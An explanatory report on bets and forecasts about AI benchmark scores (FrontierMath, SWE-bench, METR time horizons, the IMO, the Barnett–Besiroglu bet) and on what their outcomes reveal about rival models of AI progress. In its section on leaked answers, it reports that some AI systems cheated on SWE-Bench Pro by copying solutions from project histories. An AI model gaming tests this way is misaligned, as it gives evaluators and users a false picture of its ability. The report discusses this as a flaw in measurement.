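# Short-term bets on AI benchmarks as evidence about models of AI progress

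## Background: benchmarks, bets and models of AI progress

A short-term bet on an AI benchmark is a wager or scored forecast about whether an AI system will reach a given score on a given test by a given date, usually within months or a few years. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance make such bets partly because their main disagreement takes so long to settle. If one person expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 and another expects nothing of the kind before 2060, they may have to wait decades to find out who was right. But they may also expect different test results next year, which they can check then. It is harder to tell whether those results bear on the larger disagreement, and how much.

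The larger disagreement is between models of AI progress. A model of AI progress is a claim about how AI capability grows over time, definite enough to give probabilities for future results. "AI will keep getting better" does not qualify, because almost any result would fit it. (Engineers also call a trained AI system a "model", which is a different sense of the word.)

### Benchmarks and saturation

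A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks resemble school exams, with a known answer to each question and a score equal to the percentage of right answers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced an unusually hard one in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, which cover over a hundred subjects. One question is about the tendons that attach to a small bone in hummingbirds, and another is about the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short, exact answer.

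The organisers made the exam hard on purpose because older exams had stopped being informative. Leading systems already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge. Questions went to human reviewers only if several leading AI systems had failed to answer them correctly, so the first scores were bound to be low. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest score on the full set, at 8.0%.

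A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so near its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between them. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. A benchmark can only rank systems whose ability is near its level of difficulty. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while o1 and its stronger successor o3 would probably both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an easy older test. Scores change only while systems are within the range a benchmark can measure, and AI systems improve fast enough to pass through it quickly. Scores therefore follow an S-shaped curve over time, even if the underlying ability improves at a constant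 rate.

Humanity's Last Exam is well along this path. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 74.2% for the system, which was released in November 2026. That score is not quite comparable with the 8%, because Claude Fable 5.2 had tools, such as web search and the ability to run code, and the systems of early 2025 did not. An earlier Anthropic system, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a web page of results also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. If that difference of about eight points is typical, tools account for only a small part of the rise. The exam has not saturated yet and still separates the leading systems, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% in Anthropic's table.

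### Bets and odds

Phan and colleagues remarked in their paper that AI systems could plausibly pass 50% on the exam by the end of 2025. This forecast has a claim and a deadline, but nobody could bet on it as it stands because it lacks a resolution rule, meaning the written conditions that decide who wins. The rule would need to specify whether a company's own figure counts or only an outsider's, and whether the system may search the web. Such details can change the outcome. Given Claude Mythos Preview's two scores, for example, a bet that it would exceed 60% wins only if tools are allowed.

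The remark also lacks odds. "Plausible" might mean 20% or 70%, and two people could both agree with it while expecting opposite results. Odds turn the vague word into a number, and the arithmetic is short. Here is an invented example. Ann stakes $10 against Ben's $30 that some AI system will pass 50% by the deadline. If she is right she gains $30, and if she is wrong she loses $10. Call the probability of the claim *p*. Ann breaks even on average when

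30 × *p* = 10 × (1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 10/40, or 25%. In general the break-even probability is a bettor's own stake divided by the two stakes together. If money is all she cares about, Ann should take the bet only if she thinks the claim more than 25% likely, and Ben should take the other side only if he thinks it less likely than that. The conversion also runs the other way: a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* to 1 − *p*, so that 25% is 1 to 3 and 80% is 4 to 1.

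In a private wager, two people negotiate the terms and the stakes, and usually the only number left on record is the odds they agreed on. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI researchers with opposing views about how AI will develop, made a well-known bet of this kind on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

A prediction market combines many people's expectations into a single probability. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a claim comes true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 25 cents corresponds roughly to a probability of 25%. The price changes as traders respond to news, and its history is a dated record of what they jointly expected.

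Participants in a scored forecasting survey do not need to stake anything. Each writes down a probability, and after the deadline the organisers score it with a formula that penalises confident mistakes. One common formula squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not).

This report counts all three as short-term bets because each leaves a record of a probability, or a limit on one, that somebody stated before the result was known. Money gives people a reason to be careful and honest, but a result bears on a model of AI progress in the same way whether or not anyone paid out.

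### METR's time horizon

Percentage scores are hard to extrapolate because they cannot go above 100. Many bets and most of the arguments about growth therefore use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks averages the times of their successful attempts. One task, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, takes human programmers about eight hours. They must speed up trading software by writing custom code for graphics chips, without breaking anything. METR then runs an AI system six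 times on each task. The system fails more often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to its chance of success at each length. The length at which that chance falls to one half is the system's 50% time horizon. It was about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019. METR's figure for GPT-5, from August 2025, was around 2 hours and 17 minutes.

The name "time horizon" misleads people. A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the system works on its own. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the system can do whatever a person does in two hours. The tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and the human times are those of a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, rather than of someone who knows the project. Even within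 the task set, success is uneven. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The difficulty of multiplying the time horizon by a given amount also depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This matters when judging the speed of progress from a chart of doublings.

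A time horizon can in principle be any length, but in practice the task set limits how long a horizon can be measured. METR enlarged the set in January with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) but acknowledged that it still had relatively few tasks too hard for the newest systems, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers much longer tasks. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best public systems now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

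Forecasters have underestimated this pace. In early 2026 the longest time horizon on record was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast 24 hours. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. The November figure suggests that they were, though it rests on a changed set of tasks.

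### The rival models

The simplest model of AI progress is steady exponential growth, in which the time horizon (or some other measure of capability) doubles at a fixed interval. METR first estimated the interval at about seven months, which multiplies the time horizon by 3.3 in a year. People who share this model can still bet against each other if they disagree about the interval. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

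Superexponential growth is growth in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The best-known reason to expect it is that AI systems do part of the work of AI research, and better systems do more of it, so the next improvement comes sooner. There is now evidence for the first step of this feedback loop. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic from the inside, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its finding that the company's index of benchmark scores has risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. This fits superexponential growth, in which the rate would keep rising, but it also fits a single shift from one steady rate to a faster one.

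Others expect an S-curve, in which growth speeds up, passes an inflection point and levels off. Capability might level off because some input runs short, and Ho and colleagues mention slower growth in computing power for training as one possibility. This S-curve in capability is different from the one that scores follow on any single benchmark because they can't exceed 100%. METR does not fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no slowing in the time horizon. It also warns that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can imply very different ceilings, which is a problem for bettors too.

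In the last of the rival models, progress comes in sudden jumps, when a new method produces abilities that the old trend did not predict. The usual example is the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend line to the data up to September 2024 and found that the following year's systems were only slightly above it, so this jump was modest. There is more dispute about Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the end point of the feedback loop), the blogger thezvi grants that the public record alone is consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but argues that the unreleased systems in METR's report on Anthropic rule this out.

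### What the scores mean

Some observers also hold that benchmark scores rise faster than real usefulness. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared benchmark-based estimates of the time horizon at 80% success with what Google and OpenAI have published about AI on their own staff's work. He estimates that AI systems reach 80% success on that work only for tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six AI systems on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update contains a similar result. METR asked AI systems to design new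 evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

AI agents are becoming more useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' average success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varies widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished systems to users.

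This view is about what scores mean and is compatible with any account of how fast they grow. Naam could accept every doubling on METR's chart and still deny that the chart describes office work. A bet on a score may therefore not help settle this dispute, because both parties may expect the same score.

People often treat a benchmark score as if it should help decide between the growth models. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted METR's new measurements of GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. They included an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against the superexponential model in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. The model's curve reached four hours at the end of 2025, and the commenter did not see how any system could get there in time. On Naam's copy of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reaches four hours in early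 2026, a few months behind the curve. A bet against the curve would have won, but the winner might well have drawn the wrong lesson from it. If someone wins a bet on next year's benchmark score, what has she learned about which model of AI progress is true?

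## What the outcome of a benchmark bet measures

Someone who wins a bet that a benchmark score will pass an agreed line by an agreed date learns that somebody published such a score. This doesn't establish that AI became more capable, because the outcome also depends on the benchmark and on how systems are tested and scored. The benchmark must contain tasks that newer systems can do and older ones could not. Somebody must run a newer system on those tasks, with enough computing power and suitable tools, and publish the score. The system must earn its score by solving the tasks, without having seen the answers or benefiting from marking errors. If two evaluators report different scores, whoever judges the bet must pick one. The benchmark must also still be the one the bettors had in mind when they agreed terms. If any of these conditions fails, a bet on progress can lose despite a real advance,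 or win when capabilities have changed little.

### Which problems came up

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which secondary-school students write proofs for six problems. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six, just enough for a gold medal. Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on whether an AI system would win gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was weak evidence of progress because of the particular problems set that year.

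The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. His MOHS scale puts the easiest olympiad problems at about 5, medium ones around 25, hard ones around 40 and "brutal" ones at 50.

| Problem | Field | Chen's rating | What the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it, with long algebra in place of one geometric insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground out a solution |
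| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it by the direct route that people also take |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it by the direct route |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it by the direct route |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, five problems had difficulty ratings of 25 or below and the sixth was rated 50, so a system that could only just solve problems rated 25 and one that could solve problems rated 45 would both have solved five. This was bad luck, because since 2000 only one other olympiad has had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems have been rated 50.

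AI systems had already solved harder problems than the five they solved at the 2025 IMO. In May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO, including one rated 40, but missed gold. The systems that won gold at the 2025 IMO solved nothing there rated above 25. Epoch AI therefore places their ability between "medium" and "brutal", and adds that their failure on problem 6 rules out only extremely rapid progress.

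One weakness in the argument is that the ratings are one expert's judgement of what people find hard. Problem 1 was the easiest for humans, but none of the publicly available AI systems tested by MathArena, a site that runs AI systems on mathematics contests, could solve it. The key step is to see that removing one line along the side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Language models tend to be poor at such spatial reasoning, and the experimental systems needed paragraphs of algebra to make the step. Epoch AI guesses that they only needed more time to find this workaround. Even if that is right, the problem would rate well above 5 on a scale of difficulty for AI, and solving it was something new.

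The medal did show an improvement in reliability, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The best public system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3 in the best of four attempts, and for each attempt, MathArena had it choose among 32 of its own candidate solutions. The experimental systems could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps.

How much progress the gold medal represents depends on what one thinks AI still lacks. Suppose a system solves each of five problems 60% of the time. It solves all five in about 8% of contests. If its success rate rises to 95% per problem, it solves all five about 77% of the time, even though it solves no problem that it couldn't sometimes solve before. Similarly, if a long task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, a system with a 99% success rate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.5% has an even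 chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate thus doubles the length of task a system can complete, which is what a time horizon measures. So someone who expects AI to matter because it can carry out long stretches of ordinary work should count the gold medal as progress, but someone who thinks AI lacks originality has much less reason to, since the five problems hardly tested originality.

### Computing power, tools and evaluators

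Scores reported for the same named system on the same named benchmark can differ. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 could solve about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of problems Epoch AI had assembled. Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent, independent test says try 10* (2025) reported that Epoch AI tested the released o3 the following April and got about 10%. Epoch AI's best figure for o3 has since risen to about 18.7%.

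There are several possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI's chief research officer had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the system used an unusual amount of computing power on each question. OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. It also says that OpenAI may have had a more powerful scaffold, the software that gives a system its tools and lets it work in steps.

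The gap was even wider for the smaller o3-mini. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, compares OpenAI's score of 32%, from a run in which o3-mini could use Python, with Epoch AI's 11%. One of the evaluators behind the 11% commented on the post that the public almost certainly could not get the higher performance from the system. A bet in early 2025 on whether o3-mini would pass 20% could therefore have been defensibly settled either way. The higher score shows what the system can do at great expense, and the lower one is closer to what a customer would get.

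Differences between evaluators also distort measurements of progress. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast AI results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, reviewing their forecasts, notes that the survey gave OpenAI's figure of about 25% as the starting point for FrontierMath but used Epoch AI's own evaluations for the final result, 40.7%. The gain appears to be about 16 points, but it is 22 points if Epoch AI's figure of 18.7% is used as the starting point.

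Even a single evaluator changes its methods. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text systems could work with on FrontierMath tenfold, because systems were increasingly reaching it. In February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold and limits for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that important systems scored significantly higher when re-run, although the systems themselves had not changed.

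Technical faults during testing can sometimes affect the outcome too. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on FrontierMath, its connection to the system kept failing on ten of the 290 problems, and Epoch marked them wrong after at least ten retries. The system scored 38%. It would have scored about 41% if it had answered all ten correctly, so the connection failures could have decided a bet on whether it would reach 40%.

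### Who takes part and who publishes

The outcome of a benchmark bet depends partly on whether someone tests the most capable systems and publishes the results. The olympiad medals depended on two companies deciding to enter unreleased systems. The AI Digest survey included Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity competition tasks, on which the best score at the start was 35%. The median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Many forecasters reasoned that AI companies would be reluctant to advertise high scores, which might suggest that their systems were good at cyberattacks. Epoch AI thinks this reasoning was one cause of the low forecast. Forecasters who made this mistake were wrong about what companies would publicize, which gives them no reason to change their view of how fast AI improves.

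A benchmark result can also understate progress if some models haven't been tested. RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scores the starting code's performance at 0 and that of human experts at 1. The survey question resolved at 1.13, very near the median forecast of 1.1. But that score came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. No one had evaluated Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better. If either would have, the forecasters underestimated what AI could do, even though their forecast looked accurate.

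### Leaked answers and faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programming for about a year and a half. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a system receives a description of a problem and the code from before the problem was fixed. It must change the code so that it passes tests the system cannot see. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

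Many of the benchmark's hidden tests are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One task required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. OpenAI had picked the audited tasks because systems struggled with them, and the 82 faulty ones make up 16% of the full set. As a rough illustration, if all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, the highest attainable score would be about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so the apparent slowdown in AI programming may have been partly due to scores nearing that limit.

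Forecasters in the AI Digest survey had expected 88% by the end of 2025, and anyone who bet on 85% would have lost. Before OpenAI's audit, Epoch AI had doubted that flawed tasks were holding scores down. It estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks had errors, and 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one AI system.

OpenAI's other reason is that some of the answers had leaked into the systems' training, which may explain how they could pass tests that should be nearly impossible. The projects are public, and AI companies train their systems on public code. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem description. Gemini 3 Flash could do this given only a task's identification code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a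 detail from the project's release notes that the tests required but the description omitted. Faulty tests lower scores and leaks raise them, so 80.9% could understate or overstate programming skill.

Even when an AI passes a benchmark's tests without cheating, its code may not be good enough for the project to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. They would have rejected many of these pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes to a project's code.

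OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. If the broken 30% could never be passed, no system could score much above 70%, but the best score on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%. Some of the faults make tasks easier, because the tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some systems cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

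Keeping problems off the internet reduces the risk of leaks, but someone still has access to them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3's score, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. A bettor who doesn't want to rely on that agreement can bet on the separate set of problems that Epoch AI kept private.

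### When the benchmark changes

OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and its maintainers revise it continuously. An update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks. The maintainers have rewritten about a tenth of the instructions since then, and another tenth of the tasks depend on live data from the web. The same system could therefore score differently in June and in August. Results can also be corrected later. After the year ended, Epoch AI changed the result for the AI Digest survey from 66.3% to 72.6%, which would have reversed the outcome of a bet that the score would reach 70%.

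Correcting a benchmark's errors can change scores more than a year of progress does. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, the hardest part, rose from about 35% on the old version to 72.5% on the new one, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing company's blog post. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the new score at about 75%.

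A rough calculation suggests that corrections alone could nearly double a score. GPT-5.5's 35% on the old version of Tier 4 was 17 of 48 private problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, which left 41 private ones. If GPT-5.5 still solved the same 17 and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would score 29 out of 41, or 71%. That is the best case, so different settings or luck between the two runs probably contributed to the increase as well. Whatever the cause, the outcome of a bet that GPT-5.5 would pass 50% on "FrontierMath Tier 4" would have depended on the version. Bets on which system ranks higher would have been less affected, because the order of the systems stayed much the same.

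### Thresholds and units

A bet with a threshold reduces the score to a yes or a no, which discards information about how close each forecast was. Suppose Ann expects the best score on some benchmark to be 70% next year and Ben expects 40%. Each thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the score will be within ten points of their forecast. They bet on whether it will pass 50%. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve, Ann thinks a yes is 98% likely and Ben thinks it is 16% likely. The score turns out to be 52%. Ann wins, and Ben looks badly wrong to anyone who remembers only the outcome of the bet. But the score is 12 points from Ben's forecast and 18 from Ann's, so it favours Ben.

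One advantage of a threshold is that small differences between evaluators don't matter when the score is far from it. For example, o3 failed to reach 50% on FrontierMath whichever figure one uses. But people tend to set the threshold where they disagree about the outcome, which is often close to the final score, and a few faulty problems can then decide the bet.

Even the full score is an imperfect measure of ability, because how much ability a percentage point represents depends on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both test systems on changing code in real projects, but the best score rose by 6 points in six months on Verified and by 57 points in eight months on Pro. Someone who looked at only one of them would conclude either that AI programming had almost stalled or that it was advancing rapidly, depending on which one they chose.

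Grading tasks by difficulty is of limited help in interpreting a score. About a quarter of FrontierMath's problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. Epoch AI's reviewer had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025 because he assumed systems would master most of the graduate problems, but the result was 40.7%. He concluded that the levels do not cleanly separate what AI can do from what it cannot, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

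Whether progress is speeding up can also depend on the choice of scale. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 80% one year, 90% the next and 96% the year after. Measured in points, progress is slowing, because the yearly gain drops from 10 to 6. But the best system's failure rate goes from 20% to 10% to 4%. It falls by a factor of 2 and then by a factor of 2.5, so by that measure progress is speeding up. Both descriptions are correct, and we can't tell from the scores alone which one better reflects ability.

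The time horizon is measured in human working time, which is not a direct measure of AI ability. If the horizon grows from one hour to two and then to four over equal periods, its growth is accelerating when counted in hours but steady when counted in doublings. Fithian's finding that some tenfold gains are much easier than others suggests that doublings are not equal steps in ability either. The exponential and superexponential models are both stated in doublings, so the difference between them depends on that choice of scale.

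An index that combines many benchmarks still depends on which ones somebody chose to include. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. On the software version of the index, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. An index with more programming tests could have had a different leader.

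The choice of scale does not affect who wins a bet, because a system that reaches 80% in March has reached the equivalent score on every scale. The choice matters when the winner goes on to claim that progress has sped up.

### What a resolution rule can repair

A careful rule can prevent many of these disputes by specifying the evaluator, the version of the benchmark and the set of problems. It can also state whether the system must be publicly available, which tools and how much computing power it may use, and whether the deadline applies to the system's release or to the publication of its score. It can cover what happens if nobody runs the test, or if the evaluator withdraws or corrects the result. "Epoch AI's published score on the private problems of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, version 2, for a publicly released system" leaves much less to argue about than "FrontierMath". Bettors who care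 about the size of a gain can replace the threshold with a payment that rises with each point.

If the rule fixes the benchmark version, the bettors have to accept that version's errors. In the first version of FrontierMath, 42% of the problems needed correction or removal. If the rule accepts updates, the test may become easier or harder while the bet is open. Naming one evaluator settles which score counts, but that evaluator's scaffold may understate what a system can do. A rule that defines the result more precisely also ties the bet more closely to one organisation's procedure.

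A bet's rules cannot make a company test a system that it prefers to keep quiet about. They can exclude scores based on leaked answers, but this helps only if someone detects the leak, and SWE-bench Verified was in wide use for a year and a half before OpenAI published its audit. Rules also cannot guarantee an informative set of problems. Before the 2025 olympiad, two people who had foreseen Epoch AI's objection could have ignored the medal and bet on whether an AI system would solve a problem that Chen rated 40 or higher. That would have been a good test of new ability in most years, but in 2025 only one problem qualified, and it was rated 50.

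## What the odds reveal about the bettors' beliefs

How strongly a bet's outcome supports one model of AI progress over another depends partly on how likely each bettor thought that outcome was beforehand. After a private bet, the odds are often the only evidence of what the bettors believed.

Inferring beliefs from odds usually means assuming that people accept only bets they expect to gain from. On that assumption, Ann's bet of $10 against Ben's $30 implies that her probability is above 25% and his is below it. But the bet doesn't show how far above or below 25% they are, since Ann would have accepted it whether her probability was 26% or 99%.

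In August 2026 five people bet on whether US output per person will grow by 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The terms, published as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), set $60,000 against $240,000 and give an "implied probability" of 20%. If the five are betting to make money, none of them believes that figure, because three think the probability is higher and two think it is lower.

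Even the one-sided limit requires assuming that the bettor wants the money, that a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the bet goes, that nothing else she owns depends on the outcome, and that she understood the claim. Economists have argued about whether real bettors meet these conditions. Alex Tabarrok, quoted in Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, wants newspapers to make pundits bet on their forecasts. Bryan Caplan, who is known for winning his public bets, argues on Econlib that betting clarifies what people are claiming and makes errors expensive. He thinks a single bet proves little but a long winning record is a strong sign of good judgement.

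Noah Smith objects, in an excerpt in *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, that a bet may be insurance. A programmer who would lose her income if AI improved quickly might bet on quick progress at odds she thinks slightly unfair, because the winnings would arrive when she needed them. Smith and another economist, Tyler Cowen, look for beliefs in a person's whole portfolio instead. Caplan challenges them in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* to do this for a random person. Dourado points out in *Some points on betting* that much of what people own is never traded, which makes this harder. Insurance is a minor worry for most benchmark bets, though, because winning a few hundred dollars would not make up for a lost career.

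### The Barnett–Besiroglu bet

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong gave a probability above 30% that AI was three to seven years away from extremely dangerous capabilities, and urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to raise the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two AI forecasters, thought this was overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven milestones. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and "timelines" are estimates of when it will arrive.) Barnett later reviewed the list and was shocked at how poorly he had reasoned about almost all of it.

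| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, the test of academic knowledge | The trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| One training run using 10^30 operations, or computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices | The trend, a doubling every six months, would easily get there |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
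| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt each | Incorrect programs could pass its tests |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold may be easier than he had heard |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed | Still a sound prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving software making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

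They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of these would happen by 1 January 2026. Alternatively, they would bet that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2030, if the other side staked three dollars for every dollar of theirs. Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500 on the 2026 bet, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 bet.

By the usual argument, Helm-Burger thought it more than 75% likely that at least two milestones would happen by 2030, and the other side thought it less than 75% likely. Barnett, who was on the other side, wrote at the time that he thought he had a more than 50% chance of losing the 2030 bet and had taken it because the odds were generous. His probability was therefore between 50% and 75%, a much narrower range than the 0% to 75% that the odds alone allow.

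The odds also can't show what a bettor thinks of any single milestone. Suppose someone gives each of the seven a 25% chance. If the milestones are independent, the chance of at least two is about 56%, and the person should bet on that outcome. If either all seven happen or none do, the chance is only 25%, and the person should bet against it. AI milestones are presumably partly correlated, since the same advances help with several of them.

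Barnett's confidence soon fell. In June 2022 Google's Minerva system scored over 50% on MATH, where the previous best had been 6.9%. He then gave himself about a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, although he attributed most of the surprise to the dataset being easy. By November he expected to lose both. He conceded on 16 March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

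Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the deadline, although nobody had shown that even two milestones had been met. GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required over 80% on each of the test's 57 tasks, and Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had achieved this. His concession was a new forecast. He thought he would very probably lose, and that if he won it would be on a technicality. In a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market about the bet, he attributed his mistake to having timelines that were too long and to not noticing that existing trends would make him lose unless progress slowed sharply.

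### The bet and the timelines

Some readers argued that anyone making this offer must expect AGI soon, because they give AI close to an even chance of such feats by 2026. Barnett disagreed, because he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. He and Besiroglu had chosen mostly benchmarks as neutral ground, since people who expect a sudden AI takeoff and people who expect a gradual one can both expect high scores beforehand.

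Barnett later gave a median date of 2047 for transformative AI, and a single most likely date of around 2035, in *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022). He defined transformative AI by the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or an event of similar importance. After he conceded the bet, a commenter argued that he should now accept the short timelines he had bet against. Barnett replied that it depended on what one meant by AGI. His median for AI that gets very high scores on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. Nobody could have worked out either change just from knowing that he had lost the bet.

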